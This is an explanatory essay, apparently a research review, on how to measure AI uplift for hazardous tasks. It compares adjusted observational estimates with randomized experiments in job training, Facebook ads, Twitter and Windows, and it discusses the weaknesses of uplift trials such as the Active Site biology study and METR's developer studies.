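Suppose employers give a free AI subscription to half of the driven people and half of the others in the first example. The subscription makes people more likely to use AI and affects their success only through that use. Overall, 80% of driven people and 20% of the others use AI, as before, so the raw ratio is still 3.0.

| | Free subscription | No free subscription |
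|---|---|---|
| Driven people who use AI | 95% | 65% |
| Others who use AI | 35% | 5% |
| Driven people's share of non-users | 7% | 27% |
| Non-users' success rate | 6.8% | 11.7% |

A researcher who sees that users are more likely to have subscriptions might adjust for this difference. Of the 1,000 users, 650 have a subscription and 350 don't, so the adjusted success rate without AI is 0.65 × 6.8% + 0.35 × 11.7% = 8.5%. Users succeed 30% of the time, so the adjustment raises the ratio from 3.0 to 3.5, further from the true 1.2. If driven people were less likely to use AI, the same adjustment would lower the ratio from 0.48 to 0.45.

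The bias grows because who had a subscription was unrelated to drive. Some people used AI only because they had a subscription, which made the raw comparison of users and non-users slightly more like an experiment. Comparing only people with the same subscription status removes that helpful variation. Hardly any of the people who could use AI for free and still didn't are driven, so they are an especially poor comparison group for users.

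Statisticians call a trait like the subscription an instrumental variable. They first proved this amplification of bias for linear models. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) extended the result to a much wider class of models. It holds, for example, when the instrument and the hidden confounder both make treatment more likely, neither changes the other's effect on treatment, and the confounder improves the outcome with or without treatment. The paper also gives exceptions in which the two traits interact and adjusting for the instrument doesn't amplify the bias.

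This complicates Stuart's advice to lean toward including a trait when in doubt. *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score* describes a "kitchen-sink" method that puts every trait recorded before treatment into the propensity model and tries to predict treatment as accurately as possible. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) warns that predicting treatment more accurately makes any remaining hidden bias larger. The kitchen-sink method can still work if the recorded traits together reveal the hidden one, because little bias then remains to amplify.

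According to *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), the riskiest traits to adjust for are those strongly associated with treatment (here, AI use) and only weakly with the outcome. These might include an employer's ban on chatbots or a person's stated plan to use one. But few traits affect only AI use. Companies that pay for AI subscriptions may also hire better people, and a comparison that doesn't adjust for subscriptions would leave that difference in place. Where researchers can't tell whether adjusting for a trait is worse than omitting it, they can report the estimate both ways.

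### Can detailed records stand in for motivation?

The best evidence for using many behavioral records comes from *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), a study of Facebook users. It used an experiment that randomly hid some posts in which a person's friends had shared a link. People who saw such a post were 6.8 times as likely to share the link. The researchers then tried to reproduce this result by replacing the experiment's control group with people who hadn't come across the post in ordinary use.

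| Traits in the adjustment | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | 22.4 |
| Age, gender and past sharing of links to the same website | 8.9 |
| All traits, including past sharing of links to 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |
| Randomized experiment | 6.8 |

Someone who often shares links to a news site is probably interested in its subjects and has friends who are too. Past sharing captured most of this interest even though nobody asked people about it. Adjusting for the full set of traits removed 97% of the bias, and one well-chosen behavior accounted for most of that reduction.

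Caliendo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about personality and attitudes. Their German data included work histories and traits that such studies usually lack, including conscientiousness, life satisfaction and expectations. When they matched people on the usual records, those who joined programs still differed noticeably from those who didn't in their expectations and life satisfaction. Yet adding these traits to the match barely changed most estimates of the programs' effects on employment and earnings. The researchers think work histories already contained most of the relevant information, since a trait that affects someone's next job probably affected their previous ones.

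But an estimate can still be wrong even if accounting for more traits barely changes it. Caliendo and colleagues found that wage subsidies increased employment, and the extra traits reduced this estimate only slightly. They acknowledge that the estimate may be too high because a worker gets the subsidy only if an employer decides to hire them, and the data didn't cover employers. Schünemann, Lechner and Wunsch used a different method and found that such subsidies had no significant effect on finding a job. Similarly, adding a personality test to contest records might leave an uplift estimate unchanged because personality didn't matter much, even though a difference in money or collaborators still biased it.

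Milli and colleagues doubt that records can capture users' reasons for their choices. They compared Twitter users who kept certain features, such as a personalized timeline, with users who switched them off. One likely confounder was being a "power user", someone active and technically skilled who changes settings that most people ignore. The researchers tried to account for this with account age, tweet and follower counts, and similar traits. They also used privacy settings as a sign of how much people cared about privacy. Weighting balanced nearly all 12 traits, but the estimates were still far from the results of randomized experiments.

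Milli and colleagues argue that the problem is more than a few missing traits. Platforms let people control their settings partly because nobody has a good enough model of what each person wants. But to treat those choices as unconfounded, researchers need to understand everything that affects both the choice and the result. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22", though they accept that it isn't a formal contradiction. For example, if people switch off features that spoil their experience, and spend more time on Twitter when they enjoy it, their preferences affect both their settings and how long they spend there.

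The argument is strongest when people's reasons for choosing AI are closely connected to how they would do without it. That is often likely, because people who expect little from AI may already be experts. In the Danish survey, workers who thought they would gain less than average from ChatGPT gave their own expertise as one of the main reasons. To estimate the effect on users, researchers only need to account for the reasons that also predict success without AI. For example, they can ignore a dislike of chatbots' writing style if it has nothing to do with skill or effort.

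The Twitter study also lacked the kind of record that helped most on Facebook. Three of its four comparisons measured time spent on Twitter or on the timeline, but the 12 traits didn't include how much time a person had spent there before. Better records might therefore have produced better estimates. But people who choose to use AI are more like the Twitter users, who chose their settings, than the Facebook users, who didn't directly choose to see a friend's post.

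For a hacking contest, the closest equivalent to past sharing would be a team's results on similar challenges before AI became common. Organizers may have these results for experienced teams, but not for newcomers. A contest with 1,000 entrants would also have too little data to adjust for thousands of behaviors, which was possible with Facebook's 677 million comparison observations.

Records of past behavior are least useful when the behavior is new or rare. Eckles and Bakshy found that all their adjusted estimates were about as biased as the unadjusted one for websites that few people had shared before the experiment. People attempting a serious fraud or intrusion for the first time have no earlier attempts on record, and repeat offenders have probably tried to hide theirs.

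## How often do adjusted comparisons agree with experiments?

Researchers could measure how wrong the adjusted estimates in the Facebook and Twitter studies were because both companies had also run randomized experiments. In this method, called a within-study comparison, researchers estimate an effect from an experiment, estimate it again from people who weren't randomly assigned, and check whether the two estimates agree. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, either the adjustment left some bias or the two estimates describe different people.

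The largest tests of adjusted estimates against experiments concern job training, advertising and software settings, not AI assistance. In some, the adjusted estimates came close to the experimental results, and in others they had the wrong sign.

### Four decades of argument over one job program

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work program gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and high school dropouts. Its evaluators chose at random who could take part. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used the program to test the statistical methods of the time. LaLonde kept the trainees' results but replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys, then tried to adjust for the differences. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reprint the results, including these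 estimates of how much the program changed men's earnings in 1978:

| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, education and race | Adjusted for all recorded traits, including 1975 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment's control group | $886 | $798 | $662 |
| First survey | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | −$1,228 |
| Second survey | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | −$805 |

The training program raised earnings, but comparing trainees with men in the surveys made it appear to lower them. The men in the surveys had earned an average of $19,000 or $14,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the trainees, so few of them were similar to the trainees. The fullest adjustment removed more than 80% of the bias but still showed the program lowering earnings. LaLonde also found that a model's fit to the data was a poor guide to whether its estimate was right.

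Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favorable conclusion in 1999. They used propensity scores to discard survey members who didn't resemble the trainees, and they added earnings from 1974, which help distinguish people who had one bad year from the long-term unemployed. Their estimates were close to the experimental result. But 1974 earnings were available for only 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees, and the experimental effect for these men was $1,794, about twice the effect in the full sample. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied that the success did not extend to LaLonde's original sample.

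Imbens and Xu's reanalysis supports Smith and Todd on this point. With Dehejia and Wahba's sample and the second survey, several modern methods gave estimates near $1,794. With the first survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420, and with LaLonde's original male sample, most were negative.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. The training began after 1975, so it couldn't have changed that year's earnings. Yet every method estimated that it had greatly reduced them, even in the sample where the main estimates looked accurate. The test required leaving 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the failure may only mean that adjusting for them is essential. It could also mean that trainees differed from non-trainees in something unrecorded, such as perseverance. Imbens and Xu warn that the well-known match with the experiment may have given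 researchers a "false sense of confidence".

Even where the survey comparison got the average effect right, it got the effects for individual trainees wrong. The experiment implied effects between −$236 and $3,817, depending on the trainee's traits, while the survey comparison implied effects between −$5,667 and $7,102. An uplift estimate could likewise match the true average for all users but be far off for novices, the group that safety thresholds are mostly about.

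### Facebook ads and Twitter settings

LaLonde's comparison groups came from separate surveys, which made the test unusually hard. Online platforms can draw both groups from the same population and have far more data on them. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analyzed 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with a median size of 7.3 million users. In each experiment, Facebook kept the ad from a control group and made it available to a test group, some of whom never saw it.

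To imitate a company that hadn't run an experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with people in the same group who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 traits, including interests, recent activity, up to a month of earlier purchases, and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond to the ad. They tried both propensity score matching and double machine learning, a form of doubly robust estimation that uses machine learning to predict who sees the ad and who responds. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased the share of people taking an action.

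| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For the final steps, this means a typical risk ratio of 1.05 in the experiments and 1.64 after matching. Matching and double machine learning both usually came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did. But double machine learning differed from the experiment by more than chance would explain for 75% of the 1,673 outcomes the experiments measured, and matching did so for 89%.

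Gordon and colleagues think this mismatch with experiments is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook holds an automated auction each time it has space for an ad, and the auction uses details that the company doesn't keep. Adjusting for thousands of other traits couldn't make up for those missing details. In the link-sharing study on the same platform, adjusting for one relevant past behavior removed most of the bias. So having many records doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

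Facebook's auction largely determined who saw the ads, whereas the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study chose their own settings. The study covered four features that were on by default: personalized phone notifications, personalized emails, a personalized timeline, and a filter for low-quality notifications. In each experiment, the control group never got the feature. The treatment group had it unless they turned it off, and between 1% and 10% of them did.

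The experiment gives the effect on people who kept the feature:

effect on those who kept it = (treatment group's average − control group's average) / share who kept it

Suppose the treatment group spends 60.9 minutes a day on Twitter, the control group spends 60, and 90% of the treatment group keep the feature. The effect on people who keep it is the 0.9-minute difference divided by 90%, or 1 minute. We divide by 90% because the treatment group's average includes people who switched the feature off, and it presumably had no effect on them.

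For the observational estimate, the researchers compared people in the treatment group who kept the feature with people who switched it off. They tried the raw difference, exact matching on three traits, and regression and weighting on all 12. For the three kinds of personalization, the feature appeared to reduce time spent on Twitter under every method, but the experiments showed an increase. For the quality filter, every estimate correctly showed that people blocked fewer strangers, but overstated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

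The comparison group here was the few people who rejected a default, much like the shrinking number of people who still work without AI.

### A Windows feature that some people chose and others got at random

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) uses data better suited to the test than LaLonde's. In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for two weeks on 11,475 randomly selected devices and withheld it from 423,695 others. Over the same two weeks, the researchers observed another 445,286 devices whose users could turn the feature on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature was.

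The people who opted in used their devices for an average of 54 hours over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. The recorded traits covered device use, region, manufacturer, technical specifications and the types of apps people used, but not earlier values of the outcomes.

Young and Dillon looked at two outcomes. One was a general measure of device performance, which averaged about 4 and which the feature wasn't designed to change. For this measure, adjustment worked:

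| Estimated effect on general performance | Experiment | Users' own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap, all devices | 0.433 | 1.208 |
| Raw gap, after trimming | 0.309 | 0.552 |
| Doubly robust estimate, after trimming | 0.210 | 0.206 |

Trimming means dropping devices whose traits made their users almost certain to opt in or almost certain not to. Here it removed a third of the non-users' devices but only 8% of the users'. Before trimming, only the doubly robust estimate was consistent with the experiment, but after trimming, the results from simple regression, matching and weighting were too.

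The estimates also depended on how the machine learning models were tuned. These models have settings that control how closely they follow the data, and researchers can choose the settings by checking predictions on data the model hasn't seen. Models that predicted better generally gave estimates closer to the experiment, while estimates from the worst ones were no closer than the raw gap. One common type of model, left on its default settings, gave an estimate of −55. Researchers can check predictions without knowing the true effect, so they can tune models this way even when there is no experiment. Young and Dillon also averaged 50 versions of each model, because results vary with how the software randomly splits the data, but this made less difference.

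The estimates of 0.206 and 0.210 have standard errors of 0.056 and 0.077, so their close match is partly luck. The experiment's assignment also may not have been fully random. Among devices assigned the feature, 11.5% had a history of low use, compared with 15.2% of those not assigned it. That is a standardized mean difference of 0.11, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.01 in groups this large. Young and Dillon also adjusted the experimental estimate, which lowered it from 0.309 to 0.210. The two estimates therefore agree partly because both adjust for the same recorded traits, and an unrecorded trait could have biased both.

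The other outcome was a yes-or-no measure that the feature was designed to change. Without the feature, it was positive for about 99% of devices. In the experiment, the feature reduced this share by 43 percentage points. The estimate from users' own choices was a reduction of 54 points, and none of the methods came much closer to 43 than the raw gap did.

Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder. The traits were a standard set that Microsoft's product team uses in many analyses, and they hardly predicted this outcome. Given one opted-in device with the outcome and one without it, a model using the traits picked out the one with the outcome 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Poor prediction doesn't prove that a confounder is missing, because an outcome may depend mostly on chance. But if one was missing, traits that predicted the outcome this poorly could hardly have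 served as a proxy for it.

The gap may also exist because the feature affected the two groups differently. The experiment included only devices whose users had not already opted in, so its 43-point estimate applies only to people who hadn't chosen the feature. The effect on those who had chosen it could have been 54 points, perhaps because they used it more. For the confounder to explain the whole gap, about 12% of the opted-in devices would have had a negative result even without the feature, compared with about 1% of the others. That hidden difference is possible but would be very large. The data can't separate the two explanations. In an uplift study, confounding would mean that the estimate for users was wrong, while a difference in effect would mean that it was right for users but wrong for everyone else.

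A standard sensitivity analysis did not reveal the 11-point gap, and it made the estimate that disagreed with the experiment look more robust than the one that agreed. Young and Dillon calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce each estimated effect to zero. For the targeted outcome, where the estimate disagreed with the experiment, the confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation both in the outcome and in who opted in. For the general measure, 1.3% would be enough.

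This happened because the check tests whether the true effect could be zero. An error of 11 points in an effect of 54 points doesn't change the conclusion that the feature had a large effect. The general effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could have accounted for all of it. Someone who needs to know whether a model's uplift exceeds some threshold should test the estimate against that threshold instead of zero.

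The comparison did better at ranking groups of devices, putting them in the same order as the experiment did, from most to least affected. But it estimated a fall of 41 points for the least affected group, compared with 23 in the experiment. A similar uplift study might correctly find that AI helps novices less than experts, yet report nearly twice the true figure for novices.

### Does uplift research need randomized trials?

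*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)*, which proposes 33 guidelines for uplift trials, argues that safety thresholds and model release decisions require causal evidence. It notes that "differential motivation among AI adopters" can make AI look effective when it isn't, and says that randomization solves this problem if researchers do it properly. A stricter view is that only randomized trials can attribute uplift to AI, because no observational study could record every relevant difference between people.

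The Facebook and Twitter results support the stricter view. Gordon and colleagues conclude that experiments will remain necessary to measure the effects of ads, and Milli and colleagues call studies of users' own choices a "poor alternative" to experiments. But the link-sharing study and Microsoft's general performance measure are counterexamples, though the second is weaker evidence than it first appears. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that in medicine, observational studies have sometimes produced remarkably similar results to trials.

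Some researchers who run uplift studies also accept alternatives to trials. Paskov and colleagues include "quasi-experimental" evaluations in their definition of uplift studies, and the experts they interviewed suggested using natural experiments and gradual releases of AI tools. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* objects to the idea that an uplift study should test a hypothesis at all. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, arguing that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Companies' safety thresholds, however, do call for something close to one. Detailed descriptions can reveal how AI helps, but they don't show how often the same people would have succeeded without it.

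Adjustment has sometimes worked, so it is too strong to say that only trials will do, but it is hard to know when it has worked. The Twitter estimates had the wrong signs despite good balance, and the error at Microsoft went undetected by a sensitivity analysis with a reassuring result. Placebo tests have a better record in these studies, because they raised doubts about the job-training estimates even where those estimates happened to be right on average. Imbens and Xu consider adjusted estimates highly credible when such tests support them. Their example is a study of lottery winners, which had six years of earnings from before each win and passed easily. A contest organizer with old results could run a similar test by checking whether this year's AI users already outscored their matched non-users before AI tools existed.

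The errors also have no consistent direction. Adjusted estimates were too low for job training and too high for ads, and they had the wrong sign in most of the Twitter settings. An uplift researcher therefore can't correct an estimate by subtracting a typical error from these studies.

### From ordinary software to hazardous tasks

People use AI on a hazardous task because they want to succeed at it, so success is more like Microsoft's targeted outcome than its general performance measure. A side effect they weren't thinking about is less likely to have influenced their choice to use AI. But one study with two outcomes is weak evidence that adjustment works less well for the outcome people are aiming at.

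Intent is also likely to matter more, because a serious intrusion or fraud may take months of effort and a willingness to break the law, while turning on a Windows feature takes only a little curiosity. *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, notes that proper incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on participants' performance in uplift studies. If incentives can change performance that much, an unrecorded difference in motivation between users and non-users could too.

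The records are also much poorer, so even the best methods from the Microsoft study would have little usable data. Microsoft measured the same traits and outcomes automatically on every device, and the feature was either on or off. Crime records miss many failed attempts, and people use AI to varying degrees. Hacking contests have reliable scores, but NeuroGrid had only 120 AI teams, compared with more than 20,000 opted-in devices in the Microsoft study.

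Contest organizers could measure the bias on a proxy task by copying Microsoft's design. They could randomly assign some entrants to work with or without AI, let the others choose, and check whether an adjusted comparison of users and non-users in the second group matches the randomized result. A match would support using adjusted comparisons in similar contests, but it would be much weaker evidence that they work for offenders, whose reasons for using or avoiding AI include the fear of getting caught.

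In one respect, hazardous tasks may be easier to study. Gordon and colleagues found smaller errors for ads when few people would have bought the product anyway. Selection bias comes from differences in how often users and non-users would succeed without AI, and those differences can't be large if almost nobody would succeed. Suppose users succeed in four of every 1,000 attempts at a task, and we have good reason to believe that even highly skilled, determined people would succeed in at most one without AI. Then AI accounts for at least three of the four successes, however different users are from non-users. This estimate doesn't require matching, but it requires a complete count of attempts and a trustworthy upper limit on how often the most capable users would succeed without AI.

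## Do randomized trials escape the selection problem?

Random assignment stops people from choosing whether to work with AI, so researchers don't have to guess the reasons for that choice. But people still choose whether to volunteer, whether to keep turning up and how much to use the AI they receive. If researchers compare people who made different choices, that comparison is observational.

### The Active Site trial

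In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The results appear in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

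Three of the tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they are a proxy for the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's main measure was whether a person completed all three. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
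|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (not a core task) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The lottery assigned people to groups without regard to any trait, including unrecorded ones such as drive, so the internet group's results estimate how the AI group would have done without AI. The staff who scored the results didn't know who had used AI.

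Randomization still leaves chance differences between the groups. For example, 12 people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the internet group. That is a standardized mean difference of 0.40, four times the usual limit for matched data. But the intervals in the table already account for chance differences like this.

### What nine completions leave uncertain

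Before the trial, Active Site expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people with AI had completed all three tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

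Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that results on the easier tasks could inform the estimates for the harder ones. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore more than double the chance of success or reduce it by about a quarter, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helps.

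The model also estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, although the AI group had completed them slightly less often. This reversal depends on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Most successes were in handling small volumes of liquid and growing cells, so the pooled estimate may not accurately reflect AI's effect on the harder tasks.

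AI looks more helpful by measures of partial progress. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. However, these aren't 21 independent results, because someone who never starts a task misses all of its steps.

The table can't isolate AI's help with virus production either, because participants first had to succeed at cell culture. Among those who did, about 26% of the people with AI went on to produce the virus, compared with 21% of the people without it. If AI got some weaker participants through cell culture, the people with AI who reached virus production were less able on average than those without it, and the gap understates how much AI helped with that task.

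### Regular attenders

The trial's clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in AI's favor would occur about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). The researchers then looked only at the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded, and the P-value fell to 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

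| | With AI | Internet only | Extra successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 11 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 11 |

The AI group had 11 more successes in both comparisons. The second comparison dropped 25 people, 21 of whom had failed, so the same difference of 11 was a larger share of those who remained. The risk ratio rose only from 1.25 to 1.28. Both P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would roughly double them, leaving the regular attenders' result at the significance threshold.

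Having AI may affect who keeps attending, so attendance is a post-treatment variable. Almost equal numbers stopped attending regularly (13 with AI and 12 without), but different kinds of people may have left each group. Suppose AI makes no difference, and 60 of 100 people in each group complete a task. Twenty people in each group then stop attending. In the AI group, all 20 had failed and left in frustration. In the internet group, 12 of the 20 had already completed the task and left for other work. Among regular attenders, the success rate is 75% (60 of 80) with AI and 60% (48 of 80) without it.

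Nothing that extreme seems to have happened in the Active Site trial, where two of the people who left each group had succeeded at cell culture. Comparing the full groups is still safer, because random assignment created them and they don't depend on what anyone did afterward.

Neither comparison measures the effect of using AI, as opposed to having access to it. Regular attenders in the AI group counted as engaged even if they had used the study's tools only once in eight weeks. Two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without using AI, and the others' use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process.

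### Heavier users

If AI helps, we might expect people who use it more to do better. Within the AI group, each additional standard deviation of use multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. For someone with the group's average 69% chance of success, that would mean a rise to about 75%, with an interval of 61% to 86%.

In Hong and colleagues' data, people who used AI more did somewhat better, and the interval is compatible with both a large benefit and some harm. Hong and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that these people "did not perform better" and see this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success.

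Even a precise odds ratio wouldn't give the effect of heavier use, because participants were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how much to use it. Someone whose cells keep dying has more questions than someone who succeeds on the first try. Suppose light use raises anyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points and heavy use by 20. Suppose also that able people, who would succeed 60% of the time without AI, use it lightly, while less able people, who would succeed 40% of the time without it, use it heavily. The light users then succeed 70% of the time and the heavy users 60%, so heavier use looks harmful although it helps twice as much. If keen people both asked more questions and worked harder, the bias would instead make heavier use look more helpful than it is.

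The trial also gives some idea of which traits researchers would need to match on. Prior biology experience, an obvious choice, hardly predicted success at cell culture, perhaps because all the participants were close to beginners. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test did predict it, and the odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score. Few contest organizers or AI companies would have such scores. Even Active Site has them for only 127 people, because it gave the test at the end of the study.

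### Lack of skill or bad advice?

Assembling DNA was the one task on which the AI group did worse. Participants had to choose suitable materials and methods, then do the work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task. Most of the failures therefore appeared to come from a lack of practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach.

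*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, so the researchers recoded the step using what each person had recorded in their notebook as used in their last attempt. By this measure, only 29 people had chosen materials and a method that could have worked.

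| | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| People who could have succeeded at the practical work | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate | 21% | 41% |

The trial's outcome is the same under both codings, but the explanation differs. Much of the failure now comes from choosing the wrong approach, a problem participants could have solved at a computer. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

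It is hard to predict from the transcripts how much more. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. But the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for the others, even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how those participants would have done. In the internet group, which had no AI advice, 18% of participants completed this task, so wrong answers from a chatbot were not the only obstacle.

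### Novices at a computer

A trial without any laboratory work found a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They answered over 17% correctly with AI and about 5% without it. The participants used several of the same models as the Active Site group, so better AI can't be the main reason the results differ. Answering questions requires no manual skill, and a model can sometimes supply the whole answer.

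The AI-assisted novices were about 3.5 times as accurate, based on the ratio of the two accuracy rates. The researchers report 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The trial combined two designs. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI over two months, moving to a new task each time. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences such as intelligence, which matters with only ten participants. But participants could still learn something with AI and use it on the next task without AI, which would make AI look less helpful. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds, and each worked either only with AI or only without it, usually on a single programming task. About 15 people attempted each of these tasks, too few for random assignment to balance the groups reliably.

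The participants' motivation may have inflated the measured benefit of AI. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by using AI when they weren't supposed to. But it also gave them little reason to struggle through a hard question without AI. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices.

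On one task set, a long virology problem, people without AI scored slightly higher than people with it (0.58 against 0.53). The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper containing the key information, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the paper. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task, so the result is only weak evidence about how a better baseline affects uplift.

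### People who won't work without AI

A trial can only assign people who agree to take part. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment. Such a rule excludes few people when the volunteers are beginners who can manage without AI, but more when they use AI every day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem while studying software developers (METR, 2026). In its first trial, in early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. For a second trial, beginning that August, it recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

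By then, more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that "AI can finish" in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

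Suppose a developer has ten tasks like that and ten others that take ten hours alone and nine with AI. Across all 20 tasks, AI cuts the total from 300 hours to 110, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the second ten, the trial finds a saving of 10%. That is correct for the submitted tasks, but it is a poor estimate of the saving across all the developer's work.

Some selection also happened after random assignment, which is more damaging because it can make the estimate wrong even for the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it was.

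In METR's raw estimates, AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how large.

One way to keep such people in a trial is to let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same programming task and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Measuring the newer model's advantage over the older one could help a company decide whether to release its next model, but it can't show how much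 uplift the older model already provided over working without AI.

### Paid students are not attackers

Trials of hazardous tasks can't recruit real attackers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in a RAND-led project. Most of the studies they discussed recruited whoever was convenient to reach, through partner organizations, social media or targeted invitations.

In the Active Site trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. All participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, so their pay didn't depend on how well they did. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which helps keep the groups comparable but doesn't make the participants resemble someone determined to build a weapon.

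A determined person could also do things the trial ruled out. Participants worked four hours a day, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask anyone for advice. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Removing the deadline could change the estimated uplift in either direction. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the full eight weeks. Given a year, the internet group might catch up, in which case AI would save time without changing who succeeds. But on the harder tasks, where the AI group got further but rarely finished, more time might let more of its members finish.

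### Secret AI use, AI skill and changing models

Some members of a comparison group may use AI anyway. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the risk is greater than in a drug trial, where people who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Like undetected AI use among scammers, this cheating makes AI look less useful than it is. If a fifth of the comparison group cheats and AI helps them as much as it helps the AI group, a true effect of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.

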